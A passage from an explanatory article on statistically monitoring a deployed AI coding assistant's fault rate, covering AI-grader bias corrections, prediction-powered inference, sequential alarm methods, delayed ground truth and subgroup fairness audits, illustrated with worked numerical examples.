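Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. In tests on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. But each trial split the same data at random, so the grader's error rates could not change much.

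Now let the specificity fall to 96% without anyone noticing. The grader flags 47,600 suggestions, or 4.76%. The company still uses 97% in the formula and gets

$$\frac{0.0476 + 0.97 - 1}{0.77} \approx 2.3\%$$

It would conclude that faults had more than doubled, although the assistant hadn't changed. If the specificity had risen to 98% instead, the formula would have given about −0.3%, which would at least have shown that something was wrong.

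A one-point difference in specificity is also hard to measure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from scientific peer reviews as similar or not, and corrected the results with the same formula. In a check on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (97%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals, but still had to assume that the error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs.

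### Why a grader's error rates change

A grader's verdict can depend on more than whether the code is correct. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that small changes to the grader's prompt, such as cues about the author's authority or the length of the code, pushed verdicts in a consistent direction. Accuracy rose when the cue pointed to the right answer and fell sharply when it pointed to the wrong one. The two models it compares most closely are small, so the effects may be weaker in the best current graders.

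The order in which a grader sees code also affects its judgment. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compared graders' preferences with developers' and found that the measured accuracy of leading general-purpose models differed by 8% to 24% depending on whether the measure took order into account. A company can avoid this problem by having the grader judge one suggestion at a time, or by showing it each pair in both orders.

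Using several graders reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI graders' and people's ratings of how wordy models' answers were. The AI graders' ratings correlated much more strongly with text length (0.87) than people's did (0.44). If a new prompt makes the assistant's suggestions longer, a panel of AI graders might therefore change its verdicts even though the code is just as good.

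Sensitivity can change too, because graders find some faults harder to recognise than others. In one test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to fix it. If a better assistant stops making the mistakes that are easy to recognise, the grader may catch a smaller share of the rest.

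Old error rates are therefore risky to use after the assistant's model is updated. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction magnifies any mismatch in error rates by $1/J$, where $J = S_e + S_p - 1$. The grader in the example has a $J$ of 0.77, so the magnification is mild. But when Fiedler had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions, $J$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one model's error rates for both could make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

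An AI grader is least useful when its findings never reach the people who need them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the automated check that decides whether a conversation has failed flagged none, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. The AI grader did notice problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. It had only three categories to score, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The automated check did not use the grader's scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

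No correction could have recovered the fault rate from that check. If a grader passes everything, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 100%, so the correction formula gives 0/0. The company needed to repair the wiring, and it found that out because people read the conversations.

### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

The company has to check some suggestions by hand to measure the grader's errors, but it would often do better to use those reviews to estimate the fault rate directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of the same number of reviews. By their formula, a grader that is equally good at recognising faulty and good suggestions must be right about 96% of the time before the corrected estimate is more precise than the direct one at a fault rate of 5%, and about 99% at a fault rate of 1%. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot preferences was good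 enough, although one was on an easier set of questions.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the reviews differently. The grader judges every suggestion, and people check a random sample of them. To get the estimated fault rate $\hat r$, the company subtracts the grader's average error in the sample from its overall result:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

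Here $g$ is 1 if the grader flags a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and $y$ is 1 if people judge the suggestion faulty and 0 if they don't. The first sum covers the $N$ suggestions that only the grader has judged, and the second covers the $n$ that people have also checked. At the usual fault rate of 5%, the grader from the last example flags 6.85% of suggestions. Suppose it flags 70 in a random sample of 1,000, while people find 52 faulty. The grader has flagged 1.8 percentage points too many, so the estimated fault rate is 6.85% − 1.8% = 5.05%.

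The 95% interval is

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{g-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{g}}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{g-y}$ is the variance of the grader's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_g$ that of its verdicts. With a million verdicts the second term almost vanishes, so the precision depends on how much the grader's errors vary. A poor grader can make the interval wider than human reviews alone would. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$ in both sums and choosing $\lambda$ to suit the grader's quality. A useless grader gets a weight near zero, which leaves the ordinary human estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed weight the estimate remains unbiased, even if the grader is biased.

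The table shows the margins, in percentage points, for the example grader with 1,000 human reviews and about a million AI verdicts.

| Method | 5% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | ±1.35 | ±0.62 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±1.5 | ±1.4 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | ±1.2 | ±1.1 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±1.0 | ±0.56 |

At a fault rate of 5%, the best weight makes 1,000 reviews as informative as about 1,800 without the grader. At 1%, they are only as informative as about 1,200, because most of the grader's flags are wrong at that rate. A million AI verdicts therefore save the company some reviewing, but far less than one might expect from so many.

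The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues makes no assumptions about the grader's accuracy, but it does require the checked suggestions to come from the same distribution as the rest. (They also extend it to some kinds of shift.) The grader must not have learned from the checked sample, and the human verdicts must be right. If the company draws a new sample every month, a fall in the grader's specificity does no lasting harm, because it shows up in the new sample and the formula subtracts the resulting error. If the company kept using last year's sample, the formula would correct for the grader's error rate from last year, which may no longer be accurate.

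Lee and colleagues point out that, when a company has only an old sample, their correction remains valid even if the fault rate has since changed, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't. The prediction-powered estimate is generally not valid after such a change. A company with new reviews every month should therefore prefer the prediction-powered estimate, while one with a fixed set of old reviews has to trust that its grader is stable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds an alarm on the prediction-powered estimate, and the alarm also requires some new human verdicts in every round. Rao and colleagues list how to divide the work between people and automated checks as an open question.

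### When reviewers disagree

In all these calculations, the human verdict counts as correct. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly, and they assume that reviewers either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes.

Suppose two programmers check the same 1,000 suggestions and each calls 50 of them faulty. Both reject the same 30, and each rejects 20 that the other accepts. They agree on 96% of the suggestions, but mostly about code that is obviously fine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.58. The fault rate is 3% if both must object, 5% by either reviewer's own count, and 7% if one objection is enough. Reviewing more suggestions would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range.

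Even 7% could be too low, since both reviewers may overlook the same fault. If every objection is justified and the two miss faults independently, we can estimate the total from the overlap. The second reviewer found 30 of the first one's 50 faults, or 60%, so the second reviewer's own 50 are probably about 60% of all faults, which puts the total at about 83. But subtle faults are hard for everyone to spot, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones, and the true number would be higher still. On the other hand, some objections will be mistaken. In the experiment on AI-written assertions described earlier, programmers rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

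A written standard and a third reviewer for disputed cases can settle many disagreements, particularly those that arise because one person didn't run the code. Other disagreements are about what counts as good. One programmer may reject a working function because it is hard to read, while another accepts it. The company could report the average share of reviewers who would accept a suggestion in such cases. That figure depends on who the reviewers are, since a project's maintainers may be much stricter than its newest programmers.

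The problem is greater for tasks with no single right answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked people whether the errors inserted for their experiment had made the answers invalid. The reviewers said yes for 92% of answers to technical requests but only 59% of pieces of creative writing. If a tool drafts replies to customers, its reviewers can agree on whether a reply gives the right refund period, but they may never agree on whether it is friendly enough. If the company asks only questions that reviewers can agree on, its fault rate will be more reliable but will leave out much of what customers care about.

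## When does a change justify an alarm?

Suppose the company tests every day whether the fault rate has risen, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the fault rate stays the same all year, the company should expect about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05 ≈ 18). Somebody has to investigate each one, and after a few months people may stop investigating them.

Pooling all the reviews so far into one estimate doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate can still cross the alarm threshold by chance each time it is checked. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once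 in more than 10% of runs. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, found a similar effect in simulated mortgage data. A single month's 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, but all 36 monthly intervals over three years did so in only 14% to 18% of runs.

The Bonferroni correction works here too if the company knows how many times it will look. For monitoring with no end date, it could allow half of the 5% for the first look, a quarter for the second, and so on. But the tenth look would then get only 0.005%, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that under this rule the intervals stopped shrinking even as data accumulated.

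### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots each period's result against a limit fixed in advance. The earlier rule, which raises an alarm when a monthly sample of 400 contains 29 or more faulty suggestions, is a simple example. Two averages describe how well such a rule works. The average run length is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, which is nearly three years for this rule. The average detection delay is the average time to an alarm after a real change.

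A control chart judges each month separately, so a small but lasting rise can go unnoticed. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of faulty suggestions in the month's sample and $k$ is an allowance. To look for a rise from 5% to 6%, the company could set $k = 22$, halfway between the 20 and 24 faults expected at those rates, and raise an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 15. Four months with 25, 27, 26 and 28 faults would each stay below 29, but $S_t$ would go from 3 to 8, 12 and then 18, which would set off the alarm. These settings give a false alarm roughly once in ten years and take about eight months to detect a rise to 6%. A monthly limit with equally few false alarms would take nearly twice as long.

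The calculation requires a definition of normal results, and a CUSUM can also respond to the wrong kind of change. Xu simulated a model that predicts which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. A CUSUM detected a weakening link between the model's scores and the outcomes after a median of 16 months, compared with 45 months for a statistic that ignores the total number of early repayments. But the CUSUM also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only that total had risen sharply, while the slower statistic never did. Fixed industry thresholds did worse. In a simulation where the mix of loans varied in cycles, a PSI threshold raised an alarm in every run where the link hadn't changed.

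### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with a joint guarantee. If $r$ is the true fault rate and $[L_t, U_t]$ is the interval after $t$ reviews, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(L_t \le r \le U_t \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 95\%$$

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees this only for a single $t$ chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the company can check the result after every review and stop at any point, even when the result looks most alarming.

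Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. After 1,000 reviews at a 5% fault rate, an ordinary interval has a margin of 1.35 percentage points, while a standard confidence sequence has a margin of about 2.1 points, even when tuned for that sample size. Xu found that over 36 looks, confidence sequences were about as wide as intervals with a Bonferroni correction. After 240 looks, however, they were 27% to 34% narrower than intervals that divided the permitted error over an unlimited number of looks.

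### An alarm on the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to raise an alarm only when a change does enough harm. They track the running risk, the average expected fault rate from the start of monitoring until now:

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the expected fault rate in period $i$. For the coding assistant, the method would work as follows:

1. **Measure the starting point.** Reviewers check a random sample from the original period, and the company calculates an upper bound $U$ on the original fault rate.
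2. **Choose a tolerance.** The company decides how large a rise, $\varepsilon$, it will accept.
3. **Keep checking.** Reviewers check a random selection of new suggestions, and a confidence sequence gives a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk.
4. **Compare.** The company raises an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

Suppose reviewers found 50 faults in 1,000 original suggestions. An upper bound at 97.5% confidence is about 6.5%. With a tolerance of 2 points, $L_t$ has to exceed 8.5% before the alarm goes off. (A cruder bound, Hoeffding's inequality, would put $U$ at 9.3%, which is why Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that take account of how much the results vary.)

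The company wanted to know about any fault rate above 7%, the true original rate plus the tolerance. But if the rate rises to 8% and stays there, the alarm will probably never go off, however many new suggestions reviewers check, because a valid lower bound will stay below 8%. The uncertainty comes from the original sample, so only a larger one can reduce it. With 10,000 original reviews, $U$ would be about 5.5% and the alarm line 7.5%.

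If the running risk never exceeds the original fault rate plus the tolerance, the probability that the monitor *ever* raises an alarm is at most $\delta$. In the example, $\delta$ is 5%, split equally between the two bounds. This guarantee holds for any kind of drift and any number of looks at the data, as long as the checks are independent and the verdicts are right.

The guarantee limits only false alarms. A monitor that reviewed no suggestions would satisfy it, because it would never raise an alarm. A year without alarms is therefore no evidence that the assistant is 95% accurate or meets any other stated figure. To support such a claim, the company would need an upper bound on the fault rate, which depends on how many suggestions it has checked.

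In experiments, the method separated harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits and then gave it altered ones, with an alarm set to go off if its error rate rose by 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error rate that much. Moving the digit within the image did, although a person would hardly notice the difference. A drift test might have flagged all three changes.

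### How averaging delays the alarm

The running risk gives old results as much weight as new ones. Suppose the assistant works for 1,000 periods at a fault rate of 5%, which then jumps to 15%. After $n$ more periods, the running risk is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 5\% + n \times 15\%}{1{,}000 + n}$$

This reaches 7% when $n = 250$. If each period is an hour, the company has to wait more than ten days, during which the assistant makes about 34,000 extra faulty suggestions. That is the delay in the true running risk, before any allowance for uncertainty. The true running risk takes about 540 periods to pass the 8.5% line from the example above, and the lower bound takes longer.

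In general, if the fault rate rises by $d$ after $T$ normal periods, the running risk takes $T\varepsilon/(d - \varepsilon)$ periods to pass the tolerance. The delay is proportional to $T$, so the alarm is slowest for a tool that has worked well for a long time. If the jump had come after 100 periods, the delay would have been 25 periods. A temporary failure may never set off the alarm. If engineers repair the assistant after 200 periods at 15%, the running risk peaks at about 6.7%, which is within the tolerance, so a monitor of the running risk correctly raises no alarm, even though customers might have wanted one.

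### Adding an AI grader

Human verdicts are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues replace the average of human verdicts in this monitor with the prediction-powered estimate from the last section. In their main tests, each step supplied one case with a known right answer and 15 cases that only a second model had judged. They allowed a high chance, 25%, of ever raising a false alarm.

One test monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues mixed in harder questions that another model had got wrong. The other test gradually added noise to images that a classifier had to recognise. The steps in the table are approximate.

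| Test | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with AI grader | Alarm with right answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 280 | 500 | 530 |
| Images | 600 | 760 | 800 |

In the language-model test, the AI grader shortened the delay between passing the limit and the alarm from about 250 steps to 220, so most of the delay remained. Better graders helped more. The alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at about step 509 with the weakest grader.

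The gain isn't larger because the grader affects the lower bound in two opposing ways. A good grader makes the estimate vary less, which tightens the bound. But subtracting the grader's errors also means that a single step's estimate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and the bound has to allow for this wider range. The method detects a change sooner only if the first effect outweighs the second. The generous limit on false alarms also shortened the delay. By Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula for a tool that is already over the limit when monitoring starts, reducing the part of the false-alarm limit that covers new data from 20% to 5% would nearly double the delay.

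### Alarms without right answers

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to monitor a model without new correct answers. They train a second model, the error estimator, on old checked cases to predict how large the first model's errors will be. Its individual predictions can be inaccurate, as long as it scores most of the cases with large errors high enough for a threshold to separate them from the rest. The monitor then tracks the share of new cases above the threshold.

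Say the error estimator originally flags 4% of the assistant's suggestions, of which three quarters are faulty. It therefore flags 3% of all suggestions correctly and 1% wrongly. Later it flags 8%. The monitor subtracts the 1% and concludes that at least 7% of suggestions are now faulty, compared with 5% originally. (The real method also allows for uncertainty in each figure. A more sensitive version compares the 7% with the original 3% that were both flagged and faulty.)

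Amoukou and colleagues' limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that, on average since release, wrongly flagged good cases are no more common than at the start. Suppose a new customer writes in an unusual but harmless style, and the estimator now wrongly flags 5% of all suggestions instead of 1%. The flagged share rises to 8% even though the fault rate hasn't changed, and the alarm could go off. The company can't test the assumption without checking new suggestions. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that it always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests.

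Even if the assumption holds, an estimator can still miss changes. After the pandas upgrade described earlier, an estimator given the same requests will flag the same share of them. This is an example of the impossibility result from the section on estimating accuracy.

In the largest test, Amoukou and colleagues used US census data to train a model for each state that predicted who earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and years. Their monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors without the monitor's threshold detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

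Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's own uncertainty instead of a separate estimator. Their somewhat weaker assumption allows wrongly flagged cases to become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of bad cases that the monitor misses. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, this monitor raised no alarm during the period they studied, although the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The two monitors that received one right answer per step both detected the change.

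### Watching the current fault rate

Instead of averaging over the tool's whole history, a monitor can ask whether the fault rate has exceeded a limit at any moment. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this with imaginary bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each check, bets that the suggestion will be faulty. If the limit is $\varepsilon$ and the size of the bet is $\lambda$, each check multiplies the wealth by

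$$1 + \lambda(z - \varepsilon)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a faulty suggestion and 0 for a good one. With a limit of 5% and $\lambda = 2$, a faulty suggestion multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and a good one by 0.9. If the true fault rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that someone who starts with 1 and can't expect a profit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and look as often as it likes.

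If the fault rate is 15% from the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 43 checks. If the rate is 7%, bets of this size lose money, but smaller bets, with $\lambda$ around 0.42, would bring the wealth to 20 after about 800 checks. Since nobody knows how large the next change will be, Timans and colleagues adjust each bet to the results so far.

This approach has its own problem with a long history. With $\lambda = 2$, 1,000 checks at a 5% fault rate would typically shrink the wealth to about $10^{-20}$. If the rate then jumped to 15%, the monitor would need nearly 670 checks to get back to 1, which is even slower than waiting for the running risk to pass 7%. The adjustable bets avoid most of these losses by falling to zero when faults are below the limit. But they also depend on past averages, so they can be slow to rise again. Timans and colleagues give a worst-case delay that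 grows with the time before the change. Using only the most recent results, say the last 50, can shorten the delay, but they warn that this makes a run of bad luck more likely to cause a false alarm.

Another remedy is to start a new set of bets at every check and raise an alarm when any set reaches the threshold. One set will then have started just when the change happened. This weakens the guarantee, however. A threshold of 20 now guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 checks apart on average, so the company needs a higher one. If it checks 1,000 suggestions a month and accepts one false alarm a year, the threshold is 12,000. Detecting a jump to 15% would then take about 134 checks, or four days, however long the assistant had been working well. Detecting a rise to 7% would take about 2,500 checks, or two and a half months, even with bets of the best size. *Sequential change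 detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a similar result for a related method, in which more harmful changes have a shorter expected delay.

Xu applies the idea of restarting to loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac, and uses separate alarms for changes that need different responses. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, but the model may still be just as good at telling which ones will. In that case, adjusting the predicted total is enough. If the model's scores no longer predict who will repay early, somebody has to review the model. In data from January 2016 onwards, the alarm for the total went off in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. In April 2018, an alarm for the scores indicated that the frozen model had become worse at predicting which borrowers would repay early.

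For the retrained model, the same alarm indicated in August 2019 that the connection had become stronger, but from that month on it was slightly weaker on average than before. An alarm may be a good reason to investigate even when the first explanation for it is wrong.

### When right answers arrive late

All the monitors that use correct answers can accept them late, but an alarm then describes the tool as it was when it produced the outputs being checked. If correct answers take 90 days to arrive, an alarm today reflects how the tool performed three months ago, and the company may have replaced the model since. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public data on loan defaults, builds this delay into its tests. It scores each loan when the application arrives, using a model fitted only to loans whose outcomes would already have been known. A company that tests a monitor on old data should likewise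 use only the answers it would have had at each point, or the alarm will seem faster than it could have been.

When faults take time to find, the measured fault rate can also be too low. If half of the faults are still unknown, a rise from 5% to 10% will look like a rise from 2.5% to 5%, and an alarm set at 7% will not go off. Comparing earlier and later suggestions at the same age would reveal the doubling, as long as faults were still being found at the same speed.

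Counting only settled cases can cause the opposite error. Customers may report a fraudulent card payment within days, while a bank might treat a payment as genuine only after months without a complaint. The cases settled first would then include a much higher share of fraud than payments overall. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) warns that cases settled early may not represent the rest, and that the speed of reporting can change.

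Solozobov tested what a company can detect during the wait for outcomes, which he calls the blind period. Using about 590,000 online card payments, he simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days and introduced changes whose effects he knew. Three substitutes for right answers (the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of its inputs, and its uncertainty) detected every change that affected the inputs. They missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. Because he used fixed thresholds, his results don't include a limit on false alarms from repeated checks.

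He also combines the available evidence into a score, which fell during the blind period even without drift. That drop is less informative, because the formula lowers the score as the last confirmed outcomes get older. The score could still be a useful reminder that a dashboard showing no alarms may be relying on old outcomes.

For a coding assistant, the company can avoid much of the wait by paying reviewers to check a random sample of the code within days. Any of the alarms above can use the reviewers' verdicts, but reviewers will miss some faults that only appear after the code has run for months. When those faults appear, the company can check how many were in sampled code that its reviewers had approved.

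## Can monitoring find worse results for one group of users?

The alarms in the last section track the assistant's overall fault rate, which a small group hardly affects. Suppose 2% of requests are in Hindi, and 7% of the suggestions for those requests are faulty, compared with 5% for all other requests. If the assistant makes 20,000 suggestions a month for Hindi requests, 400 more of them are faulty than at the 5% rate, but the overall fault rate rises only to 5.04%. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can hide this kind of problem in clinical models. To find it, the company has to compare the groups directly.

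### Measures that disagree

| Measure | What the company compares between groups | Needs right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | Share of outputs that are wrong | Yes |
| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the tool declines | No |
| False positive rate | Share of clean code changes that the tool flags | Yes |
| False negative rate | Share of defective changes that it misses | Yes |
| Content | What the outputs contain, such as their length, tone or design | No |

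These measures can produce different results for the same tool. Suppose the tool that marks code changes "defective" or "clean" has its usual error rates for two groups of programmers, but group B writes twice as many defective changes as group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are defective | 10% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 32% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
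| Share of all changes flagged | 8.6% | 15.2% |
| Fault rate | 5% | 8% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 21% | 11% |

The false positive and false negative rates are the same for both groups. B gets worse results when measured by the fault rate, but A does when measured by the share of flags that are wrong. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) lists another common measure, demographic disparity, which is the difference between groups in how often the tool gives a particular verdict. Here it is 6.6 percentage points. All of these figures are correct, so more data wouldn't settle which group is worse off. The company has to decide which mistakes matter most to its users.

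Refusals can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the assistant answers all 1,000 requests from one group and gets 50 wrong. It refuses 100 of another group's 1,000 requests and gets 36 of the remaining 900 wrong. The second group has the lower fault rate, 4% instead of 5%, but it receives 864 good suggestions instead of 950.

### A gap that has existed since launch

If the fault rate for Hindi requests was already 7% in the first month, comparing later months with it won't reveal the problem, and the same is true of any fault present from the start. Dividing the traffic by language doesn't help if the company compares each language only with its own past. A monitor that reports changes in either direction might raise its first alarm about Hindi when engineers fix the problem and the fault rate falls to 5%.

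The company therefore needs to compare Hindi requests with other requests from the same month. This comparison doesn't depend on the launch period being normal, but it requires enough checked suggestions from both groups.

### How many reviews a small group needs

Distinguishing a 7% fault rate from a 5% one takes about 2,200 reviews in each group, according to the formula for comparing two fault rates. The company can use a stratified sample, drawing that number at random from each group. The 4,400 reviews would take between four and five reviewers a month of full-time work.

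A simple random sample of 4,400 suggestions would include only about 88 for Hindi requests. To have the same chance of detecting the gap, the company would need

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(0.07-0.05)^2}\left[\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{0.98}+\frac{0.07\times 0.93}{0.02}\right] \approx 65{,}000$$

reviews in all, or 65 full-time reviewers. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second term in the brackets, for the small group. Stratified sampling has one complication, which is that half of the reviewed suggestions now come from 2% of the traffic. Their plain average would put the overall fault rate at 6%, so the company has to weight each group by its real share to get back to 5.04%.

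The next table shows roughly how high one group's fault rate must be for the company to have an 80% chance of telling it apart from the other group's 5% rate, if both groups have the same number of reviews.

| Reviews in each group | Detectable fault rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 2,200 | 7% |

A fixed threshold does not account for differences in group size. Suppose a company investigates any group whose measured fault rate is above 7%. If a group's true rate is 5% and reviewers check 50 of its suggestions, they will find four or more faults about 24% of the time, which is enough to exceed the threshold. A large group with a true rate of 6.9% could stay below the threshold for years. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes both failures and proposes tests that adapt to group size. The tests also give the smallest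 gap that could be detected in a group of that size, which defines a "no-power zone" where there is too little data to reject the assumption of fairness.

Combining user characteristics creates smaller groups and more comparisons. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience, which gave 18 kinds of user to compare with a neutral case. They calculate that 18 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction reduces this risk, but for the coding assistant it would raise the number of reviews needed from 2,200 to about 4,100 per group, or roughly 78,000 in total. If one of the groups made only 0.2% of requests, reviewers would have to check everything it received for two months.

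If reviewers look at all the groups first and then investigate the worst one, that group may look worse only by chance. For example, if they check 50 suggestions from each of 18 groups, and every group's true fault rate is 5%, there is an 86% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 10% or more. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict than trying to avoid any false alarm. They consider identifying the most affected subgroup after a model has got worse to be an open problem.

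An AI grader could check many more suggestions, but its errors may differ between groups. For *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) had men and women solve the same programming tasks with a language model. The resulting code passed tests at similar rates, but AI reviewers approved women's code in 70.6% of reviews and men's in 62.9%. The 1,067 reviews covered only 97 submissions, so they are weaker evidence than reviews of 1,067 separate submissions would be. The gap ranged from under 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 16 for Llama models run by the company Groq. Before trusting a gap that an AI grader reports, the company should have people check a random sample of the grader's verdicts in each group and correct for each group's errors separately.

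### When nobody recorded the group

The log shows the language of a request but usually not the programmer's gender, age or ethnicity. The company may try to guess these traits from a proxy, such as a name or location. US regulators have done this for lending, because credit card and car loan companies generally can't require applicants to state their race. One method estimates race from surname and address, and regulators used it to support a $98 million fine against a car lender.

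*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how guessing which group people belong to can distort the measured gap between groups. For example, a bank might have 100 loan applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. If the bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns all applicants to their neighbourhood's majority group would calculate approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

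In another example, the bank slightly favours B within each neighbourhood. It approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich one, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The true overall gap is 10 points in A's favour, but the auditor would calculate 46. In both examples, the auditor's wrong guesses are related to who gets a loan, because the members of B mistaken for A live in the rich neighbourhood, where they are more likely to be approved.

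Chen and colleagues propose weighting people instead of assigning them. Each applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives exactly 40 points in the first example and about 18 in the second. If $A$ is a person's group, $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the proxy, then with enough data the error in the estimated approval rate for group $u$ approaches

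$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[A=u],\,Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)}$$

The covariance is zero if group membership makes no difference to approval among people with the same proxy value. This condition holds in the first example but not in the second. An auditor who doesn't know people's groups can't check whether it holds.

The researchers also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their own race. They used the racial make-up of each applicant's census area as the proxy. Assigning people to a group overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Assigning only people whose group was at least 90% certain increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unclassified.

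Random errors in guessing programmers' groups from their names shrink the measured gap. Suppose two equally large groups of programmers get faulty suggestions 5% and 7% of the time, and the guesses are right 80% of the time, whether or not a suggestion is faulty. The measured rates will be 5.4% and 6.6%. The gap falls from 2 percentage points to 1.2, so detecting it takes about 6,100 reviews per group instead of 2,200.

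Writing style would be an even weaker proxy. Janzen and colleagues trained a model to predict gender from programming prompts, and it predicted correctly about 60% of the time for people whose prompts it hadn't been trained on. On a separate set of 79 prompts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 58% for always guessing "man". If monitoring identified gender with 60% accuracy, the 2-point gap would appear as 0.4 points, and detecting it would take about 55,000 reviews per group.

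*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* instead uses quantification, which estimates what share of a set of cases belongs to a group without deciding who belongs to it. A company needs only these shares to compare groups. For example, if it knows what share of the flagged and unflagged changes each came from women, it can work out how often the tool flags women's changes. But the company still needs some cases with known groups to learn how the proxy relates to group membership, and that relationship has to hold for new cases.

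### How complaints can hide or invent a gap

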